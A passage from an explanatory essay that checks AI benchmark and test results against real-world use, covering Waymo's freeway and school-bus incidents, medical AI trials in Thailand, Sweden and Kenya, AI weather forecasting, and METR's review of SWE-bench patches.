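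### Freeways and school buses

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, for both its own cars and the human benchmark. The millions of miles behind it therefore provide very little evidence about freeways, where the company had problems in 2026.

On 18 May Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. California restricted the service. Waymo made changes and paused freeway rides nationwide, then gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get round Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A department spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly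 entered zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Waymo replied that the November incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it again paused all freeway rides. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses on city streets. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district documented 19 times in the 2025 school year when a Waymo illegally passed one. Waymo said it had completed a software fix on 17 November 2025, but reports continued. On 6 November 2026 federal regulators opened an investigation covering 2,895 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In one case,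 a car stopped behind the bus, received help from a remote operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

These incidents are consistent with the crash figures, because a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone does not add to the injury count. A driver can likewise run red lights for months before hitting someone, so regulators have good reason to act on dangerous driving without waiting for injuries to appear in the crash figures.

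Even when harm occurs, an average can hide it if the situation is rare. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes through a construction closure and that a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as on other miles. Its overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%. That increase would be easy to miss, even though the construction workers would be in serious danger.

Shared software makes this worse. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse others. One closure near Burlingame apparently confused three. Shared software also lets one successful fix correct the whole fleet. But the fixes that followed the freeway incidents in May and the first school bus reports did not end either problem, and this counts against Waymo more than the original mistakes do.

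Neither case shows that Waymo's cars drive worse than people in these situations. To find out, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses and closures the cars had encountered, and how often human drivers make the same mistakes.

### Whether, when and where

The optimists were right that the method would work. The Urban Challenge led, through some of the same engineers, to driverless taxis that carry the public. These taxis injure far fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but they still need remote helpers, which the early promises left out.

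The sceptics were right to doubt the executives' dates. Waymo opened its public service near Phoenix 13 years after the Urban Challenge, and had the San Francisco service that Brooks described after about 17. But Brooks's own date for that service was about eight years too late, unless one accepts his objections about remote staff and drop-off points. The sceptics who thought Cruise's collapse had settled the question were proved wrong within a year.

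Cummings's argument has held up best on the question of where these cars can work, which is still open. In 2016 she worried about police directing traffic, and ten years later a Waymo's response to a police traffic break helped get the company banned from California's freeways. Snow is another gap, and Brooks noted that at the start of 2026 Waymo had not promised a date for any city that commonly gets significant snow.

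## Medical AI, where trials can test the claim

In November 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." *Should I have become a radiologist?* (Kawthalkar) quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he said it would take ten years at most.

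### Reading images and being a radiologist

The forecast followed a run of successes with ordinary photographs. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label pictures, by a wide margin. Within three years the best networks labelled those pictures about as accurately as people. X-rays are also pictures, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* recounts that Hinton expected software to overtake radiologists because it would have broader experience. But success at labelling everyday photographs was weak evidence of how well software would do hospital work.

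The profession grew instead. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expected the specialty to grow by another 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the average radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000, which does not suggest a surplus of radiologists.

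Hinton revised the claim in May 2025, in an interview for Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together.

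The narrower claim has some support. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, whether or not the radiologists had its help. But Hinton was wrong to treat a forecast about this skill as a forecast about the whole job, because one type of image is a small part of radiology, and radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. Even his outer limit of ten years has passed, and a country that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists.

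### Eye screening in Thai clinics

MD Anderson never used IBM's cancer advisor in its clinic, so how it would have performed there is unknown. Clinics in Thailand used Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for an answer.

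*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a laboratory comparison of the software with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The software caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the graders caught 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of healthy patients (its specificity), slightly lower than the graders' 98%.

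Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed nurses using the system in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review. Google had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality, and the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system analysed images on remote servers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

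The laboratory test could not have revealed the problem with image quality, because it included only gradable images. If the system rejects a fifth of images, at the same rate for patients with and without disease, it can detect at most 0.8 × 97%, or about 78%, of cases on the spot. The clinic refers patients whose images are rejected, so they are not missed, but they lose the immediate answer that was the system's main advantage.

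Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, and better cameras and lighting can reduce the number of rejections. A later study, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), examined Google's algorithm after clinics had used it on more than 600,000 patients. In a random sample of 4,537, it detected 97.0% of severe cases with a specificity of 96.4%. The fault found in the Thai clinics was in how the system fitted into the working day, and its developers could fix that without a better algorithm.

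### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, made a model to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

Researchers checked the sepsis model against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases. It alerted on 18% of patients, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. In 1,000 stays, these rates imply about 65 cases of sepsis and 180 alerts, of which 22 would be correct and 158 false. The model would miss the other 43 cases. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* counts all the alerts as incorrect, which slightly overstates the failure.

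Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap between Epic's own tests and these results to the model's use of antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so in old records this input helped the model "predict" cases that someone had already recognised, but it doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed anything.

The hospitals did not detect the problem through everyday use. According to Sánchez, this is because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's accuracy across a whole population. A nurse may know that many alerts are false, but has no list of the patients the model missed. The check covered only one health system, so the model may have done better or worse elsewhere.

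### Chatbots and the people who consult them

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues tested whether chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

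The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a scenario. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The chatbots alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, while their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show where the information was lost.

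| Group | Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | Chatbot mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions in each person's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Some of the loss occurred before the chatbot answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary details. A doctor would have asked about them, but the chatbots often did not. More was lost when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two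 people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and only one was told to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Chatbots sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

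The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in pain may describe symptoms more fully or take advice more seriously. The study also dates from autumn 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. Better medical knowledge alone would not help much, because these models already named a relevant condition nearly every time, but a model that asks better questions might help.

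Doctors can have the same difficulty. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

An accuracy score compares a system's answers with the correct ones, while a *randomised trial* in normal practice compares the outcomes of patients whose care includes the system with those of similar patients whose care does not. Chance assigns patients to the groups, so the groups should differ only in the use of AI, apart from accidental differences that shrink as the trial grows. Because the trial takes place in normal practice, its result reflects all the problems in the previous cases, such as poor photographs and ignored advice.

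The largest such trial here is MASAI, which tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

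Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29%. Their reading workload was 44% lower than in the control group. If workload means the number of readings, about one in eight examinations in the AI group still had two readers.

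Finding more cancers with less work could still be harmful if the AI system missed dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

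The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a set margin, here 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of the interval is below 1.20, so the AI met that standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that AI cut later diagnoses by 12%.

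Sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, so sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. In a group of about 53,000 women, the AI helped find roughly 74 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

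Most of the extra cancers would thus probably not have been found within two years. Some would have been larger by the next screening, so finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. A panel of European experts, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considered a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, so it cannot show whether the women benefited.

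MASAI is still strong evidence that a laboratory skill carried over to clinical use. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said many Swedish regions had already begun using AI in screening. The software takes over many second readings while a radiologist still looks at every mammogram, which resembles Hinton's revised forecast.

### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Primary care clinicians see everything from colds to heart defects, a much broader task than checking mammograms for cancer. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, tested whether a language model could help them. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a serious concern the officer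 must acknowledge.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool. Outside doctors, who did not know which visits involved AI, rated a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

Those figures come from the second phase of the rollout. In the first month, clinicians often ignored the red alerts, so treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed them how often they left serious alerts unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The model was the same throughout, so evaluators who stopped after a month would have blamed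 the AI for a problem that managers could solve.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the notes. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

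A second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), directly measured whether patients benefited. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. This occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

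After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort the raw comparison.

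The trial makes a large effect on treatment failure unlikely. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

Expert reviewers did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. They also rated 92% of a sample of red-alert advice as mostly or definitely safe, and judged that clinicians had responded to it without good reason in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may understate what Penda's coaching could achieve. It also began four days after the end of the first study, in which clinicians using AI had learned to avoid some common mistakes. If any of them were in the trial's control group, the difference between the groups would shrink.

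Better diagnoses may also help in ways that a 14-day count misses. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a baby who seemed to have a cold. The tool advised checking his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had sent him home, he might have recovered from the cold and been counted as a success. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates how the tool could benefit patients even when a trial finds "no significant difference in treatment failure".

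### New versions and new hospitals

Trials are slow compared with software. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its final results in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* has since compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

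A hospital can take this as evidence that the update did not worsen the ranking. But tests on stored images cannot show whether radiologists will respond differently to the new version's marks, and bad advice can mislead even experts. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. An update that makes fewer mistakes could still do more damage if the remaining ones are harder to spot.

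Doctors can also change after AI is introduced. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors in Poland found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only an early warning that doctors may lose skills they stop practising. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI when the tool is new would not detect such a loss.

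Moving an AI system to another hospital can remove its benefit even if the software works just as well there. In the MASAI trial, AI saved work because Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so there is no second reading to eliminate. Penda already audited its clinics and gave staff regular feedback, which may have left less for the AI to improve than in a weaker clinic. But a weaker clinic might also lack the managers who got clinicians to use the AI.

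The gain in cancer detection seems to carry over to other screening programmes. The European panel cites studies without random assignment in which AI increased detection by 17% and 18%. Those figures are less reliable than MASAI's because the women or the radiologists may have differed between the groups. Still, they make it less likely that the Swedish result was specific to Sweden.

Hospitals cannot run a new trial for every update, but they can check random samples of a system's work, as Brant and colleagues did in India. If a hospital had reviewed 200 randomly chosen Epic alerts, it would have found about 24 real cases of sepsis, enough to show that most alerts were false. It would also have had to examine patients who triggered no alert to find the cases the model missed.

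## Weather forecasting, where test results carried over

Weather services can check every forecast within days by comparing it with the actual weather. They also have detailed records going back decades. Developers can therefore test an AI model on almost the same task it will do in use, and models that did well in tests soon did nearly as well in practice.

### Learning from past weather

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and a supercomputer solves the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. An AI model starts from the same kind of estimate but predicts the change using patterns learned from past weather records.

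Google DeepMind's GraphCast was among the first AI models to rival the best physics models. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, an archive made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, which combines old observations with a physics model to estimate past weather everywhere, even where nobody measured it. GraphCast takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then treats its own prediction as the latest weather and predicts again, taking 40 steps in all to produce a ten-day forecast. The team trained the network to reduce its average squared error.

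GraphCast's developers tested it on data from 2018 onward, which was not in its training data. Such a test can still leak information about the future, because ERA5's estimate for a given hour can draw on observations made up to nine hours later. ECMWF's live forecasts can draw on only three hours of later observations. The developers therefore started GraphCast's forecasts only at times of day when ERA5 had the same three-hour limit.

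GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and *lead time* (how far ahead the forecast looks). It produced a forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while HRES took about an hour on a supercomputer. The comparison left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have known errors.

### The meteorologists' objections

Massimo Bonavita, a scientist at ECMWF, set out the main objections in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023). The paper examined Pangu-Weather, a similar model from Huawei. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were blurred. Its grid points were about 28 kilometres apart, but it lost realistic detail in features smaller than 500 to 700 kilometres.

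Blurring makes storms in a forecast too weak. Five days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hectopascals for Typhoon Doksuri. The physics model predicted 957, and the actual pressure was 944 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The winds and pressures Pangu-Weather predicted also did not fit together as physics requires, and the air in its forecast rose and sank about 40% too slowly, which matters for predicting rain. Other researchers had found that Pangu-Weather lacked a realistic "butterfly effect", in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

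Bonavita suspected that blurring also improved the AI models' scores. To see how, suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal chances, and raise the wind there by 40 miles per hour. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, the forecast is wrong by 40 in both towns, for a total squared error of 3,200, so the average error is 1,600. A forecaster who predicts an increase of 20 in both towns always has a total squared error of 800, half that average, even though the wind never rises by 20 in either town.

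Lam and colleagues had already checked for this by blurring the GraphCast and HRES forecasts, each by the amount that most reduced its error. GraphCast still won on 88% of the combinations, so blurring explained little of its lead. But that lead did not help anyone who needed to know how strong a storm would be. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) examined Storm Ciarán, which hit Europe in November 2023. It found that AI models predicted the storm's path about as well as physics models did, but substantially underestimated the peak winds, which did the worst damage.

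Rare events were another worry. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns. The broadest evidence came from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which examined every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some point on the grid broke the record for 1979 to 2017. HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Fuxi, at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang told the University of Geneva that the models behaved "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

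### How developers responded

The models in these studies each gave a single forecast, and a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Weather services had long dealt with uncertainty by running an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes. Developers began training AI models to produce ensembles too.

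DeepMind trained its WeatherNext 2 model on a score that removes the reward for blurring. The score is the average gap between the ensemble's forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average gap between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better. In either town of the earlier example, an ensemble scores 20 − 0 = 20 if all its members predict 20, and 20 − 10 = 10 if half predict 40 and half predict 0. An ensemble therefore scores best when it predicts full-strength storms in the right proportions.

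This changed the results for record heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue that Zhang and colleagues had compared unlike things, because HRES simulates one possible future while the AI models estimate an average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues instead compared ensembles for 2022, including a version of ECMWF's physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

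| Ensemble | Improvement in forecasting whether a heat record would fall, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast (DeepMind) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (DeepMind) | 24% | 9–17% |

Both studies can be right, because they tested different kinds of model. The newer one covers only heat in a single year, so it does not settle the question for wind or cold. Its definition of a record also stops at 2017, so a model trained on later years may have had similar heat in its training data.

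The physical flaws have shrunk but not disappeared. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that small errors do grow into large ones in four newer models, though the models still misrepresent how energy moves between large and small scales. Bonavita had accepted that some users do not need physically consistent forecasts, and someone who wants to know where a hurricane will land may be one of them.

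The tendency to forecast storms as too weak proved harder to fix. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a DeepMind ensemble was better than ECMWF's physics ensemble at locating about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but still made peak winds too weak. One likely reason is that ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones, so a model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will underestimate them too. For its hurricane forecasts, DeepMind therefore also trained a model on records of nearly 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's three-day forecasts of both track and strength were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

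### From tests to daily forecasts

ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, a little over two years after the GraphCast paper. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat physics models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast. An ensemble version, which runs 51 forecasts, followed in July. Andrew Charlton-Perez, who had led the Ciarán study, called the first launch "a huge milestone", according to the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025).

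The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in late June 2025. Its staff first checked the models' past performance, then treated the season largely as an experiment. The NHC measures *track error* as the distance between a storm's predicted position and where analysts later place it. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that DeepMind's model had slightly lower track error than the official forecasts in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model beat the official track forecasts from two to five days ahead, in a season when those forecasts were setting records for accuracy. The official Atlantic forecasts of intensity, a storm's maximum sustained wind, were as good as DeepMind's or better.

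DeepMind's lead in track forecasting grew in 2026. Through 6 September, its track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The average official five-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 nautical miles, so a 30% improvement on that would be nearly 50 nautical miles. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were only about as good as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, an NHC tool that blends several models and corrects their usual errors.

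These figures cover part of one season, and 30% is the largest gap at any lead time. James Franklin, the former NHC official who compiled them, is also a co-author of DeepMind's paper, as are Cangialosi and Martinez. That is a reason for some care, but the figures are based on distances on a map, which leaves little room for favouritism.

The official forecasters also accepted a handicap on accuracy, which is only part of what makes a forecast useful. They can see DeepMind's earlier forecasts and could copy them, but they change their own gradually because officials may be planning evacuations around them. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smaller average error, but its forecasts jumped around from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

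The next month the model did well on both counts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first had Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed from the outset to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. One storm proves little, but Isaias fits the pattern of two seasons, though Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science operations officer, has said that physics models did better on some storms in 2025.

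### Why the results carried over

The tests closely resembled live forecasting. Developers gave their models the same kind of data that a live forecast starts from, and scored them on real weather from years the models had not been trained on. DeepMind also measured track error as a distance, as the NHC does.

Mistakes also show up quickly. The NHC issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, each predicting a storm's position up to five days ahead, whereas self-driving cars had to drive tens of millions of miles to provide good evidence about serious crashes. Forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so the 538 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, but they are enough to reveal a bad model within a season or two.

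The weather also does not change in response to a forecast, so the conditions that expose a model's weakness stay as rare as they were in the test. In Go, by contrast, opponents searched for KataGo's weakness and then used it in game after game.

Finally, the AI does only part of the work, and people still issue the warnings. The NHC already had a routine for comparing new models with old ones, and it could run an AI model beside the others without risking anyone's safety. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's hurricane forecasters, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, and that an algorithm does not assess a storm's structure from live aircraft and satellite data (eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)). Ordering evacuations without human involvement would be a much harder test for a model.

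These explanations are difficult to separate using a single success, but ECMWF's experience with hurricanes helps. In 2025 AIFS predicted tracks very well, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms. Quick checks, human oversight and an atmosphere that doesn't react to forecasts applied equally to both, but the tests were better suited to tracks. Average error is a good test of the large-scale winds that steer a storm, but cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid, so a model can score well while getting their peak winds badly wrong.

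Intensity is also harder to predict, which could explain some of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because DeepMind's model, which was trained on records of real storms, did well on intensity in the same season. In August 2026 ECMWF added a correction to the single-forecast version of AIFS that cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms.

### A warmer climate and storms without precedent

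Climate change makes the past a worse guide to the future, so a model could forecast less accurately in use than it did in tests. Gradual warming seems manageable, because weather services can retrain their models before the climate changes much. Lam and colleagues trained versions of GraphCast on data ending in different years and tested them all on weather from 2021. The version trained on data through 2017 was still competitive with HRES, and the one trained through 2020 did better.

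An unprecedented storm is more dangerous, because it arrives before anyone can add it to the training data. The evidence on how well AI models would forecast one is mixed. The older models in Zhang and colleagues' study fell short in proportion to how extreme the weather was, as one would expect of a system that cannot go far beyond its examples. But Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. If that explanation is right, AI models may be able to predict a storm that is new to one region but not one unlike anything on Earth since 1979.

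Forecasters would have some protection against AI errors because they still run physics models, which make different errors. Agreement among several AI models would be less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues found that the three they tested tended to make mistakes on the same record-breaking events, possibly because all had learned from ERA5. AI models also depend on physics models for their training data and, in most cases, for the estimate of current weather from which each forecast starts. A weather service that stopped maintaining its physics models because the AI scored better on average would lose both its independent check on the AI and the source of much of the AI's accuracy.

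## Software and freelance work

A computer can check some software work in minutes by running the program's tests. AI developers can also use such tests as rewards in training, which is a large part of why AI has improved so quickly at coding. But a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, or do something slightly different from what its users wanted. Much of the argument about coding tests is about how often this happens.

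### How SWE-bench scores a repair

*SWE-bench* (2023), the best-known coding benchmark, consists of faults that people have already repaired. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can report a fault (an *issue*) and propose a change to the code (a *pull request*). Each project's *maintainers* decide which changes to merge. For the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 issues from 12 popular projects written in Python, along with the pull requests that resolved them.

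The model receives the code from before the repair and the text of the issue, and must write a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. A computer then runs two sets of tests, as Epoch AI explains. The first set failed before the human repair and passed after it, so a patch that passes has probably fixed the fault. The second set passed both before and after, so it shows whether the patch broke something else. The benchmark's builders confirmed these results by running the tests on both versions of the code, according to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). A patch that passes both sets counts as a success, even if the code is clumsy.

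In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues in SWE-bench. By early 2025 the best agents resolved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 issues that people had checked for faulty tests. Researchers have since built harder successors, such as SWE-bench Pro, with longer tasks in more complicated projects.

The tests can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI notes that some reject valid solutions because a developer wrote them to check one particular change. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, so a model could score below 100% without having made a mistake. Tests that accept incorrect solutions turned out to be the bigger problem.

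### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how lenient the tests were. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

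Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

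Some of the rejected patches were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported fault. METR also counted how many patches the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores, which suggests that most of the gap was not due to patches that needed only a little polishing.

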